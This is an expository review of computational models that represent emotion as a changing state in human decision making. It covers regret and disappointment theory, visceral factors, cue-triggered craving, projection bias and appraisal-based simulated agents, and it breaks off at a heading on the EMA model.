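# Emotion as a changing state in computational models of human decision making

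## What it means to treat an emotion as a state variable

Most formal theories of choice describe a person who has beliefs about where each option leads, puts a value on each possible result, and picks the option that comes out best. These theories leave out feelings. Economists wrote a good deal about emotion in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries but rarely did for most of the twentieth (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014, *Emotion and Decision Making*).

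A newer family of models represents emotion as a quantity that events raise or lower. Some of it carries over from one moment to the next, and its current level affects what the person believes, wants or chooses. Economists, psychiatrists and people who build simulated agents have all written such models.

### The vocabulary, and the quarrel over it

Affect is the general term for feeling states. Rust (2026), in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, finds broad agreement on only one property that all these states share, which is valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant they feel. States with similar valence can differ in arousal, or how activated a person is. Excitement and relaxation both feel pleasant, but excitement involves more arousal.

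An emotion is a fairly short feeling state with an object, such as fear of a dog. A mood changes more slowly, sums up many recent events, and has no single object. The DSM-III, the 1980 edition of the American psychiatric manual, compared emotions to weather and moods to climate. On many accounts, an emotion results from an appraisal, in which the person weighs an event against her goals and beliefs. For example, a tiger causes fear on a path but may cause excitement behind a safari fence.

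Researchers do not agree on these definitions. One popular textbook treats emotion and affect as the same thing. The American Psychological Association defines mood both as a short-lived state and as a disposition that may last for weeks. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux uses the word "emotion" only for conscious experience, while others allow for unconscious emotions. A few, including the philosopher Paul Griffiths, would drop the category from science because they think nothing unites its members.

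A modeller can work without settling what an emotion is, because a model defines the variable by what changes it and what it affects. Two models of "emotion" may therefore concern different things.

The number of variables a model uses for emotion also matters. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but in a 1993 experiment that Lerner and colleagues describe, angry people tended to hold individuals responsible for how life turns out, while sad people tended to attribute it to fate or circumstances. A model with a single good-to-bad number cannot reproduce this difference. It needs a second variable, or an appraisal step that records who seemed to be in control.

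### States, parameters and two equations

A state variable changes from moment to moment, and its current value depends on its past, whereas a parameter stays fixed over the period the model covers. In a bath with a leaky plug, the water level is a state and the size of the leak is a parameter. Predicting the level a minute from now requires knowing the current level, the size of the leak, and whether the tap is running.

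Someone in a bad mood on Tuesday may be cheerful by Thursday, but someone with an anxious temperament is prone to anxiety on both days. In a model, mood is a level that changes over time, and personality determines the settings, such as how strongly events change that level and where it settles when nothing happens.

The general form takes two equations. Call them the state equation and the response equation:

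state(t) = F( state(t−1), event(t) )

behaviour(t) = G( state(t), options(t) )

F and G are rules whose parameters may differ between people. The state equation gives the new state from the old one and whatever has just happened. The response equation turns the state into something an observer can see, such as a choice or a number on a rating scale.

Malamud, Guloksuz and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the dynamics, reactivity and controllability of moods in depression*, use a standard version. For a single feeling it reads:

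z(t) = a·z(t−1) + h + c·u(t) + noise

x(t) = z(t) + more noise

Here z is the person's true mood, which nobody observes directly, and x is the rating the person gives. The number a sets how strongly a mood persists, u is the event, c is the strength of its effect, and h is a constant that, together with a, sets the resting level. Suppose a is 0.8 and h is 1. With no events and no noise, mood settles at h/(1−a), which is 5. Someone who starts at 7 moves to 6.6, then to 6.28, and so on towards 5. With several feelings at once, a becomes a table of numbers, some of which describe how one feeling affects another, such as how much sadness now lowers cheerfulness later.

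Malamud and colleagues warn that if an analysis leaves out input events, the fitted model will attribute their effects to the person's internal dynamics. For example, if a man stays cheerful through a whole evening with friends, a model fitted without a record of the company will make his cheerfulness seem slow to fade.

### Three places where emotion can enter a decision

Take a gamble that pays 20 dollars with a 50% chance and otherwise nothing, against a sure 9 dollars. A person who values money at face value puts the gamble at 10. A common choice rule turns values into probabilities:

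P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(value of gamble − value of sure thing)))

The parameter β sets how strictly choices follow values. With β at 1, this person gambles 73% of the time.

If the person becomes afraid, fear could change their beliefs, so that the chance of winning seems only 0.8 times what it is. It could change their utilities, so that ending up with nothing counts as losing 4 dollars. Or it could leave both unchanged and alter the choice rule, adding a bias worth 2 dollars towards the safe option. The numbers below are invented to make a point about evidence.

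| Where fear enters | Worth of the gamble at a 50% chance | Worth at a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10 | 18 |
| Belief | 8 | 14.4 |
| Utility | 8 | 17.6 |
| Choice rule | 10, less a lean of 2 | 18, less a lean of 2 |

At a 50% chance, all three kinds of fear lower the probability of gambling from 73% to 27%. An experimenter who offered only this gamble could show that fear reduces risk taking, but not how. The effects differ when the chance is 90% and the sure amount is 16 dollars. The person whose beliefs have shifted then gambles 17% of the time, the one whose utilities have shifted 83%, and the one with the lean 50%. Experimenters can also ask people what they think the odds are.

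Some evidence supports each route. On beliefs, Lerner and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky in which people who had read distressing newspaper stories gave higher estimates of deaths from various causes, including causes unlike those in the stories. On goals and utilities, they report that sadness makes people more impatient for money and gratitude makes them less impatient.

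Some of the evidence that emotion affects the choice rule comes from rats and relies on the drift-diffusion model, in which a decision maker gathers evidence until the total crosses a threshold. *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states* reviews work by Hales and colleagues in which a drug that induces anxiety raised the threshold for responding to a signal as if it were good news. Depending on the drug, antidepressants moved the starting point towards the optimistic response or made favourable signals easier to classify as favourable. That last effect is closer to a change in belief than to a change in the choice rule, so the routes are not always clearly separate.

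Lerner and colleagues describe a similar mapping in words, concluding that emotions act through the content of thought, the depth of thought and a person's implicit goals. Content and goals correspond fairly well to beliefs and utilities, but depth fits less neatly. In the equation above, a hurried, angry person who considers fewer features of each option might look like someone with a lower β.

### A toy integrator

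The simplest state equation for mood is a leaky integrator, a running total in which each past event counts for less as time passes:

m(t) = γ·m(t−1) + e(t)

The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of an event's effect that survives from one step to the next. If γ is 0.8 and mood starts at zero, one good event worth 1 raises mood to 1, and over the next three steps mood falls to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. If a second event worth 1 arrives when mood would have been 0.64, mood rises to 1.64.

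| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good event, at step 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Another good event at step 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.84 |

The order of events therefore affects mood. A good event followed by an equally bad one leaves mood at 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, while the reverse order leaves it at +0.2. If one good event occurs at every step, mood rises towards a ceiling of 1/(1−γ) = 5.

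A forgetting factor γ of 0.8 is realistic for laboratory games. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026), volunteers rated their mood after every trial of a lottery, a quiz or a puzzle task, and the fitted factors averaged 0.78, 0.78 and 0.69 per trial, respectively. A value of γ can only be interpreted with its unit, since 0.8 per hour is the same rate of fading as 0.996 per minute.

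They also tested whether each person's settings were stable by bringing people back two weeks later. In the quiz and the puzzle task, baseline mood correlated between sessions at 0.59 and 0.46, and the weight of feedback on mood at 0.57 and 0.62. The forgetting factor correlated at only 0.22 and 0.21. The speed at which mood fades may vary from one fortnight to the next, or a short run of ratings may not be enough to estimate it precisely. When Carrillo and colleagues simulated data with known settings and realistic noise, a test called parameter recovery, the correlation between the true and recovered forgetting factors ranged from 0.51 to 0.94, depending on the model.

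Some papers write the integrator as an average. *Computational models of subjective feelings in psychiatry* (Kao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) presents a version in which mood moves a fraction η of the way towards the latest input at each step. With η at 0.2, four fifths of the old mood carries over, as with γ at 0.8. Only the scale differs, so the good event now contributes 0.2 to mood at the first step, 0.16 at the second and 0.128 at the third.

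### What counts as an event

The toy example assumed that a good event was worth 1. Many models instead use the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Kao and colleagues give the example of winning 50 dollars, which feels better when the odds of winning were 10% than when they were 90%. If losing pays nothing, the expected reward is 5 dollars at 10% and 45 dollars at 90%, so winning gives prediction errors of +45 and +5. Losing when the odds of winning were 90% gives −45. The best-known equation for momentary happiness adds up prediction errors, expected rewards and certain rewards, using the same kind of decay as the toy example.

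The model's predictions depend on its input. If the integrator receives rewards, a steady supply of them keeps mood at its maximum. If it receives prediction errors, the same supply raises mood only until the person comes to expect it, after which the input is zero and mood decays.

### Anticipated, integral and incidental emotion

An anticipated emotion is a feeling that a person predicts having after an outcome. For example, a traveller may buy insurance because she predicts that she would regret not having it if her bag went missing. She need not feel any emotion when she buys it. She predicts her future emotional state under each option and counts it as part of that option's value.

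An integral emotion is caused by the present decision, such as nerves about losing money while choosing between investments. An incidental emotion carries over from something unrelated, as when a manager argues with a neighbour at breakfast and turns down a reasonable request later that morning. Both are current states, and a leaky integrator adds the effects of related and unrelated events to the same running total without recording what each contributed, so it needs no special mechanism for carry-over.

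People may do somewhat better than the integrator, though. Lerner and colleagues describe a 1983 study by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore in which the weather influenced how satisfied people said they were with their lives. The effect vanished when the researchers reminded them of the weather, which is hard to explain with a single unlabelled total. But people don't always correct for an emotion's influence. In another experiment, people who had been made to feel disgust still got rid of their possessions, even though researchers had warned them about its effects.

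It helps to keep the two equations separate because an emotion's unwanted influence can fade through either one. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas, anger altered people's decisions at once but not after a ten-minute delay, which is what a decaying state would produce. In a 1998 study by Lerner and others, anger had less effect on the punishment decisions of angry people who expected to justify themselves to an expert audience. They were just as angry as everyone else, so the state was unchanged but its link to the decision had weakened.

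### Three things called mood

Papers in this field use "mood" for a hidden quantity in a model, the rating a person gives, and what the person feels. Malamud and colleagues write the hidden quantity as z and the rating as x. The rating can differ greatly from the hidden quantity. Carrillo and colleagues estimated that the ratings in their tasks behaved like a mixture of roughly 72% predictable signal and 28% random noise.

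A fit to ratings therefore tests the hidden quantity only through the response equation. If a woman's ratings barely move after wins and losses, the model's estimate of her sensitivity to events will be low, but she may just avoid the ends of the scale. Fits can also fail. The best mood model fit only 54% of the lottery players, and about 70% of people in the other two tasks, better than a model in which mood changes linearly with time.

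Felt experience is even harder to measure. Researchers can check answers about memory or eyesight against a known truth, but as Rust points out, there is no agreed external standard for how excited or disgusted somebody is. They usually rely on ratings instead, and even a model that predicted those perfectly would depend on people reporting their feelings faithfully. Animals can't report their feelings at all, so the rat experiments can show that a drug moved a decision threshold, but not whether the rats felt anxious.

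## Economic models that put feelings into the utility function

Economists who wanted feelings in their models had few mood ratings to work with, so they started from choices. They hoped to repair expected utility theory, which multiplies the utility of each of an option's outcomes by its probability, adds the results, and predicts that people choose the option with the highest total. As *Choice and the Relative Pleasure of Consequences* (2000) recounts, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms behaves as if maximising this total. Utility in their sense is a number inferred from preferences and need not correspond to any feeling.

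Real choices often break the axioms. One response was to widen what utility counts, so that it includes how a result feels.

### Regret over the rejected option

David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) starts from the thought that money alone may be too thin a description of an outcome. A person may learn afterwards that another option would have paid more, and may be willing to give up some expected money to avoid that experience. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published much the same idea in the same year. In their version the utility of receiving x, when the rejected option would have paid y, is

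utility(x, given y) = c(x) + R( c(x) − c(y) )

Here c(x) is what x would be worth if it simply arrived, without any choice. R is negative when the person has done worse than she might have (regret), positive when she has done better (rejoicing), and zero when there is no difference. Bell's formula has the same shape. She averages over the possible states of the world, j, and prefers A to B when

Σ p(j) · Q( c(A in j) − c(B in j) ) > 0, where Q(gap) = gap + R(gap) − R(−gap)

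If R is a straight line, this gives the same choices as expected utility theory. Regret changes the choices when Q grows more than proportionally with the gap, so that one large regret outweighs two regrets half its size. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn, with each colour equally likely, and three bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
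| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Bet A pays 1 on red, 2 on green and 3 on blue. Bet B pays 2, 3 and 1 on the same colors, and bet C pays 3, 1 and 2. Each color is equally likely. If regret subtracts the square of the shortfall and rejoicing adds nothing, then A compared with B yields 1 − 1 = 0 on red, 2 − 1 = 1 on green and 3 on blue, a total of 4. B compared with A yields 2, 3 and 1 − 4 = −3, a total of 2, so the person prefers A to B. By the same arithmetic, she prefers B to C and C to A. Her preferences are therefore circular, although all three bets offer the same prizes with the same chances.

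Economists usually take a circle like this to mean that a trader could exploit her, charging a small fee for each swap until she has nothing left. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, extended the theory to choices among more than two actions and showed that a person with such preferences need not be exploitable in this way. When all three bets are offered together, what she might regret changes, and so does the value of each bet.

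Evidence that people violate expected utility theory is only indirect support for regret. In *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, Loomes and Sugden (1987) noted that most earlier experiments had been designed with expected utility theory in mind, and they ran one designed to detect regret and disappointment and compare their importance. But in 1993 Chris Starmer and Sugden reported that much of the apparent regret in this kind of experiment came from the way the bets were displayed. People gave an event more weight when the display split it into two parts with the same prize.

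### Disappointment within one gamble

Regret compares the chosen option with a rejected one. Disappointment compares an outcome with what the same gamble might have paid. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise, Bell's 1985 model takes the expected payment as the benchmark. Winning beats the benchmark by (1−p)(x−y) and brings elation at a rate e. Losing falls short by p(x−y) and brings disappointment at a rate k. Averaging the two gives

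value = p·x + (1−p)·y − (k − e)·p·(1−p)·(x − y)

In the previous section's gamble, a 50% chance of 20 dollars, the last term is 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 2 if k exceeds e by 0.4, so the gamble is worth 8 dollars rather than 10. Fear produced the same discount in the earlier example, but this person is calm when choosing. If k equals e, the last term disappears and disappointment has no effect on choice, however strongly she feels it.

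Loomes and Sugden's 1986 version adds D( c(x) − average c ) to the utility of each outcome, where the average is over the gamble's own prizes. They made D curved and symmetric, so that the effect of a surprise grows more than proportionally with its size, whereas Bell's function consists of two straight lines that meet in a kink at zero.

### Measuring the feelings: decision affect theory

Unlike these economists, Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997) asked people how it felt to win or lose a bet. In *Decision Affect Theory*, 67 Berkeley undergraduates watched a pointer spin on a pie chart and stop on a win, a loss or nothing, then rated their feelings from 50 (extremely elated) to −50 (extremely disappointed). Each gamble had a gain or loss as one outcome and zero as the other. The gains and losses came in five sizes, from $5.40 to $56.70, and had five probabilities.

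People rated a $56.70 win 36 on average when the chance of winning had been 94%, and 46 when it had been 9%. An unexpected win of $5.40 pleased them more than an expected win of $9.70. Getting nothing felt good to people who had escaped a loss and bad to people who had missed a gain, and both feelings were stronger when more money was at stake.

Mellers and colleagues fitted one equation to all of this. When a gamble could yield a or b, and a occurs, the rated feeling is

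feeling(a) = J[ u(a) + g( u(a) − u(b) ) · (1 − s(a)) ]

J is a straight line that converts feeling into a rating, u is utility, s(a) is how likely a seemed, and g is the disappointment function. The factor 1 − s(a) makes surprising results count for more. With the published estimates, u is 56.7 for the $56.70 win, and g raises the difference of 56.7 to the power 1.16, which gives about 108. When the true chance of winning is 9%, the fitted subjective probability is 0.32, so the total inside J is 56.7 + 108 × 0.68, or about 130. J multiplies this by 0.35 and adds 1.14, which predicts a rating of about 47, compared with an actual rating of 46. When the true chance is 94%, the subjective probability is 0.64 and the predicted rating is about 35, compared with an actual rating of 36.

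In a second experiment, with 47 students, both outcomes could differ from zero. The students rated an $8 win at 26 when the alternative was a $32 loss and at 0 when the alternative was a $32 win. They rated an $8 loss at 3 when the alternative was a $32 loss, which means they were mildly pleased with the smaller loss.

The equation explained more than 99% of the variance in the average ratings in each experiment, but its flexibility helped the fit. The researchers used 20 free parameters for 100 data points in the first experiment and 20 for 156 in the second. They also changed g from a smooth curve to a pair of steps, because the students in the second experiment mostly felt good about the better outcome and bad about the worse one, however large the difference. The students believed they were playing for real money but all received the same flat fee.

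To test whether these feelings explain choices, Mellers and colleagues also had the 47 students choose between pairs of gambles, with about three days between this task and the rating task. They computed each gamble's average feeling, weighted by subjective probability, and predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher average. These predictions correlated with actual choices at 0.89, compared with only 0.20 for a rule of avoiding the gamble with the worst possible feeling.

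The 0.89 is less impressive than it looks, because ordinary expected utility makes nearly the same predictions. Averaging the feelings over both outcomes gives

s·u(a) + (1−s)·u(b) + s·(1−s)·[ g(gap) + g(−gap) ]

If disappointment and elation are equally strong, the term in square brackets is zero and only expected utility remains. In the data they were not quite equal, with fitted steps of 29 for the better outcome and −41 for the worse. After the researchers removed what expected utility could predict, the correlation between predicted feelings and choices was 0.26. Feelings after the outcome depended heavily on surprise and comparison, but choices reflected only a small part of that dependence.

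In a 1999 paper, Mellers, Alan Schwartz and Ilana Ritov had participants choose between gambles and then rate the result. They added a regret term, like the disappointment term, for cases where participants could see what the rejected gamble had paid.

### Why nothing carries over

All these theories model anticipated emotions. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, stress that such emotions are only thoughts at the moment of choice. The theories' formulas have no term for the person's previous emotional state, state(t−1). Given the same gambles and probabilities, they predict the same choice whether the person has just had a run of luck or just attended a funeral.

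The experiments did not test whether feelings carried over from one result to the next either. In the first experiment, each student rated a hundred results in a row, with the gambles in random order. Any mood left by one spin would have spread evenly over the averages, so the analysis would not have shown it.

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) distinguish these anticipated emotions from anticipatory ones, meaning the fear or dread a person feels now, while facing a risk. A later theory from Mellers's group partly accounts for current feelings. In *Reference Point Theory*, Mellers and Yin (2023) argue that people's feelings about their reference point, the position from which they count gains and losses, also matter. People who feel good about it are often loss averse, while those who feel bad about it often seek gains. Three studies supported this prediction.

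### Visceral factors

George Loewenstein's 1996 paper *Out of Control* put the present state at the centre. Hunger, thirst, pain, craving, anger and fear are visceral factors, and they differ from ordinary tastes in that they can change within minutes and respond to circumstances. A liking for jazz is the same before and after lunch, but a liking for bread is not. In the notation of the previous section, with c for what the person consumes and v for the strength of the drive, the theory is

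utility(t) = u( c(t), v(t) )

v(t) = F( v(t−1), c(t−1), stimulation(t) )

Eating lowers hunger, the smell of bread raises it, and whatever hunger remains carries over to the next moment. Loewenstein left F general, so the equations alone rule out very little. He added more specific propositions. The stronger the drive, the further people's behaviour departs from what they consider to be in their own interest. A strong drive also crowds out other goals and makes people favour the present over the future. People who are not currently experiencing a drive underestimate how much it will affect them, a claim that experiments on sexual arousal and anger have since tested.

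### States that cues switch on

David Laibson's *A Cue-Theory of Consumption* (2001) replaces the general F with a specific rule. Two cues, red and green, appear at random, and the person decides whether to consume (a = 1) or do something else (a = 0). For each cue she carries a number x between 0 and 1, which records how often she has consumed in its presence:

utility = U( a − λ·x ) + (1 − a)·ξ

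x(next) = γ·x + (1 − γ)·a, only for the cue that appeared

λ sets how strongly past habits affect the present, and ξ is the value of the alternative activity. The second line is a leaky integrator with a separate running total for each cue. Because U is concave, a high x makes abstaining especially unpleasant and so raises the value of consuming.

In an example with invented numbers, U(z) is −exp(−z), λ is 0.5, γ is 0.8, ξ is 0.8 and the future is ignored. When x is zero, smoking a cigarette adds 0.63 to a person's utility, less than the 0.8 from the alternative, so she abstains. If friends talk her into a cigarette on three visits to the same bar, x for the bar rises to 0.2, 0.36 and then 0.49. On the fourth visit a cigarette adds 0.81, so she smokes unprompted. At home, where x is still zero, she abstains.

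The state x changes only when the cue appears, so a craving tied to a bar persists through a year abroad and fades only when the person sits in the bar and resists it. A mood that decays with time would fade during that year, so the two rules predict different outcomes after a long absence.

Laibson's consumer foresees all this and chooses sensibly. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in a 2004 paper on addiction, allowed for outright mistakes. Each day a person in addictive state s first picks a lifestyle, such as going out, avoiding places with cues, or entering rehabilitation. With a probability p that depends on the lifestyle and on s, cues then put her into a "hot" mode in which she uses the drug whatever her preferences. Otherwise she stays "cold" and decides deliberately. With w for the day's utility and δ for the weight on the future, the value of being in state s is

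V(s) = best lifestyle of: p·[ w(use) + δ·V(s+1) ] + (1−p)·[ the better of using and abstaining ]

Using the drug moves a person up one state, to some maximum, and abstaining moves her down one. But she never returns to state zero, where people who have never tried the drug are, so even after recovering she remains more vulnerable than they are. She may well pay for rehabilitation and relapse in the same month, without any change in what she thinks best.

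### Overriding affect costs willpower

A mode that is either hot or cold is a blunt instrument for everyday anger or temptation. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2004), in *Animal Spirits*, proposed a continuous version, with a deliberative system that pursues broader goals and an affective system that contains emotions and drives. Their aim was to capture the familiar sense of being "of two minds". Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, developed it further. The person chooses the option x with the highest value of

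V(x) = U(x) − h·[ M(x*) − M(x) ]

U is the value of an option on deliberation, and M is its emotional pull, which depends on the person's current affective state. The option x* has the strongest emotional pull. Choosing any other option takes effort in proportion to the pull the person resists, and h is the weight given to that effort. h rises with stress and mental load and falls when willpower is plentiful.

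A manager has just received an insulting email. A polite reply has a deliberative worth of 10 and a cutting one has 6. His anger gives the cutting reply a pull of 8 and the polite one a pull of 2. Resisting the stronger pull lowers the value of the polite reply by h times the difference of 6. With h at 0.5, that value falls by 3 to 7, which is still above 6, so he replies politely. At the end of an exhausting day h has doubled to 1, the value falls by 6 to 4, and he sends the cutting reply.

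Two things change over time here. M follows the emotional stimulus, such as how recent the insult is, and willpower follows use. A simple rule for willpower subtracts the effort spent on each act of restraint and adds back some recovery:

willpower(t+1) = willpower(t) − effort(t) + recovery

The evidence for a depletable stock of willpower has weakened. Many small experiments found that people who had resisted one temptation did worse on a second task, but a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories, led by Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis, found an average effect close to zero. The choice rule does not require depletion, since h may depend on stress and distraction alone.

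A more basic difficulty is that h and M enter the formula only as a product. Suppose the manager isn't tired and h is still 0.5, but the insult was worse, so the pull of the cutting reply is 14. The penalty for politeness is again 0.5 × 12 = 6. Greater anger therefore leads to the same choice as weaker willpower, and an economist who saw only his emails could not tell which had caused it. Separating them requires data other than choices, such as a rating of anger, or a manipulation that should affect only one of them.

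### Projection bias

The models so far describe what a state does while it lasts. People also have to plan for states they are not yet in. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin assumed that people get the direction of the change right and its size wrong. Someone now in state s′, predicting how much she will enjoy c in a future state s, uses

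predicted u(c, s) = (1 − α)·u(c, s) + α·u(c, s′)

With α at 0 she predicts perfectly. With α at 1 she assumes that she will always feel as she does now.

Suppose a woman must order tonight's dinner by early afternoon, and she will be hungry when it arrives. These are invented utilities:

| Meal | When hungry | When full |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 2 |
| Small | 8 | 5 |

If she orders before lunch, she is hungry both then and at dinner, so the formula gives 10 for the large meal and 8 for the small one, and she orders the large meal. If she orders after lunch with α at 0.5, she values the large meal at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and the small one at 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, so she orders the small meal and regrets it at eight o'clock. The two cases differ only in her state when she orders. Her choice reverses for any α above 0.4.

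She carries out her plan exactly, but the plan is based on a bad forecast, so this kind of error can occur without weakness of will. The error matters most when the decision is hard to undo, such as buying a house or resigning, because a temporary state then has lasting effects.

### Preference that builds up during deliberation

Every formula above gives a value at one instant. Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend introduced in 1993, treats a decision as something that takes time. Attention moves from one feature of the options to another, each glance nudges preference one way or the other, and the person acts when preference reaches a threshold. In 2007 Busemeyer, Eric Dimperio and Ryan Jessup brought emotion into it by letting the importance of each feature depend on needs that change. For two options the outline is

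preference(t+1) = S·preference(t) + pull(t)

pull(t) = Σ attention(j, t) · need(j, t) · [ quality of A on j − quality of B on j ]

need(j, t) = desired level of j − current level of j

Because S is slightly below 1, old impressions fade. The first line is the same leaky integrator as the one for mood, but it accumulates a preference between A and B. The model represents emotion in the needs, which events and consumption raise or lower.

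Suppose a man is deciding whether to walk home through a dark park, which is quicker, or along a lit road. We ignore the randomness in attention, set S to 0.9, and assume his hurry produces a pull of 1 towards the park at each step. His preference for the park over the first five steps is 1, 1.9, 2.7, 3.4 and 4.1. He then hears a shout, his need for safety jumps, and the pull becomes −1. His preference falls to 2.7, 1.4 and 0.3, turns negative at the ninth step, and falls below −5 at the fifteenth.

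If his threshold is 3, he enters the park at step four, before the shout, but if it is 5, he takes the road. A sudden emotion therefore changes the decisions of careful people more than those of hasty ones, and a new fear takes some time to overcome a preference already built up. Static utility models cannot make either prediction. Testing these predictions requires response times and a record of when the emotional event occurred.

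### An emotional term added to the probability of choice

Yukalov and Yukalova (2026), in *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*, object to the practice of adding emotional terms to utility. Such models, they argue, have too many fitted parameters to predict much, and they assume that people always pick the highest value, whereas real people choose differently on different occasions. The second complaint has an easy answer, because a probabilistic choice rule like the one in the previous section can sit on top of any of these utilities. Their own proposal adds emotion to the probability itself:

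p(A) = f(A) + q(A)

In the simplest case, the utility factor f is an option's share of the total expected utility of all the options. The attraction factor q represents emotion and must sum to zero across the options. When they have no information about a particular person, Yukalov and Yukalova use an averaging argument to set q to +0.25 for the more attractive of two options and −0.25 for the other. To decide which is more attractive, they multiply each prize by 30 raised to the power of its probability, then add the results for each option and compare the totals. The base of 30 comes from an assumption about when a prize ten times larger outweighs a chance ten times smaller.

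The main example is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain prize of 1 (say, a million) to a gamble with an 89% chance of 1, a 10% chance of 5 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of 5 to an 11% chance of 1. No utility function can produce both choices. In the first pair, the expected amounts are 1 and 1.39, so f is 0.418 for the certain prize. Its attractiveness score is 30, against 27.7 for the gamble, so q adds 0.25 and p is 0.668. In the second pair, the chance of 5 has the higher f (0.82) and the higher score (7.03 against 1.45), so both terms favour it. The model therefore predicts the majority preference in both pairs. In the second pair, though, 0.82 plus 0.25 is 1.07, so q has to be smaller than 0.25 to keep p from exceeding 1.

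Yukalov and Yukalova checked the figure of 0.25 against published choices. The average distance between f and the observed choice frequency was 0.27 over 18 lotteries from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's paper on prospect theory, and 0.22 over 134 other decision tasks. They take this as confirmation that the emotional term, q, is right on average. But they calculate the observed q by subtracting f from the choice frequency, so it includes everything f fails to explain. Lotteries in such experiments often have similar expected values, which puts f near one half, and a typical split of three to one among participants then gives a q of 0.25 whatever its cause. Misjudged probabilities would produce the same q as a fear of getting nothing, and no participant reported a feeling.

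The attraction factor does change with time. People in the network see each other's choices, and q shrinks as they gather information:

q(t) = q(0)·exp( −M(t) )

M(t) grows with the difference between one group's choice probabilities and another's. In the simulations, one group remembers all past exchanges and the other remembers only the latest. Typically, the first group's q falls from 0.25 to 0, so its members follow expected value and no longer show the Allais paradox. The second group keeps most of its initial feeling, with q moving, for example, only from −0.42 to −0.32.

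Since M is never negative, talk can weaken a feeling but never raise it above its starting strength. This fits the experiments Yukalov and Yukalova cite, in which repeated decisions with shared information moved people closer to expected utility. The model cannot describe a crowd whose members frighten one another. Feelings also don't weaken when the groups agree. If both start with q at 0.25, they have nothing to learn from each other, so M stays at zero and the probability stays at 0.668.

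### What can be learned without measuring the feeling

Loewenstein, Rick and Cohen (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, contrast psychology, which gathered data first and put off formal theory, with economics, which built formal theory first but on unrealistic assumptions. The models in this section show the benefit of starting with formal theory. Stating a rule formally reveals consequences that are hard to see in words, such as the circular preferences that come from regret, or the fact that equally strong elation and disappointment cancel out in choice.

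Similar explanations of why a smoker keeps relapsing can make different predictions about what the smoker would pay to avoid cues. Laibson's consumer and Bernheim and Rangel's addict both understand their cues and would pay to stay away from them. A smoker with strong projection bias who is calm on Monday morning expects to be nearly as calm on Friday night, and so sees little reason to pay. How much people will spend on lockers, blocking software or rehabilitation is therefore evidence about which explanation is right, even if nobody measures their cravings.

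How quickly the state changes is much harder to determine. Of these researchers, only Mellers's group built its theory on ratings of feeling, and it collected them just after each outcome, too early to show how long the feelings lasted. The rules for how hunger, craving, willpower or need changes from one moment to the next are mostly assumptions made for convenience. Choices made at one time cannot show whether anger lasts ten minutes or two days, so a model can fit them with either duration.

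## Simulated agents that appraise events and carry emotions

Loewenstein could draw conclusions from a general rule for how an emotion changes, but programming a simulated person requires exact rules. If a virtual doctor has to answer an angry parent within a second, its program must specify which emotion the doctor has, how strong it is, when it ends and what it makes him do. Most such programs take their rules from appraisal theory, in which emotions come from weighing events against beliefs and goals.

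### From beliefs and goals to a named emotion

Many programmers start from the scheme in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (Ortony, Clore and Collins, 1988), which sorts 22 types of emotion by what the person is judging and the standard they judge it by.

| What the person judges | Judged against | Some resulting emotions |
|---|---|---|
| An event | Goals | Joy, distress, hope, fear, relief, disappointment |
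| Somebody's action | Standards of conduct | Pride, shame, admiration, reproach |
| A thing or a person | Likes and dislikes | Love, hate |
| An event and the action that caused it | Goals and standards | Anger, gratitude, remorse |

In a simple version of the calculation, the strength of a hope or fear is

intensity = | value of the outcome × its probability | − threshold

and the person feels nothing if the result is below zero. Suppose a woman has applied for a job that she values at 10, and she thinks her chance is 60%. With a threshold of 2, her hope has a strength of 4. At a chance of 15% she would feel no hope at all, unless a cheerful mood had lowered the threshold to 1, say, which would leave her with a faint hope of 0.5.

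Then she receives a rejection, and her hope turns to disappointment. If she learns that a colleague forgot to send her reference, she also disapproves of what he did, and the bad event and the blameworthy act together produce anger. If she forgot to ask for the reference, the same loss produces remorse, because the scheme tracks who was responsible.

Ojha, Vitale and Williams (2020) show in *EEGS* what a program has to store to appraise events. Each event has a source, an action, a target and a time, as in "John helps Kate". Helping usually counts as good, but an agent whose best friend helps its worst enemy should become angry, so the program also needs a record of how the agent regards each person. EEGS updates this record with experience, so the agent comes to think less of someone who keeps mistreating a person it likes.

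One event can produce several emotions at once. Other systems express the strongest one or a blend, whereas EEGS selects the one most acceptable in the situation under its ethical standards. It judges whether an action is good or bad starting from scores that Ojha and colleagues collected from people for particular scenarios. The quality of any computed appraisal is limited by the values and probabilities people supply.

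### One decision in EMA

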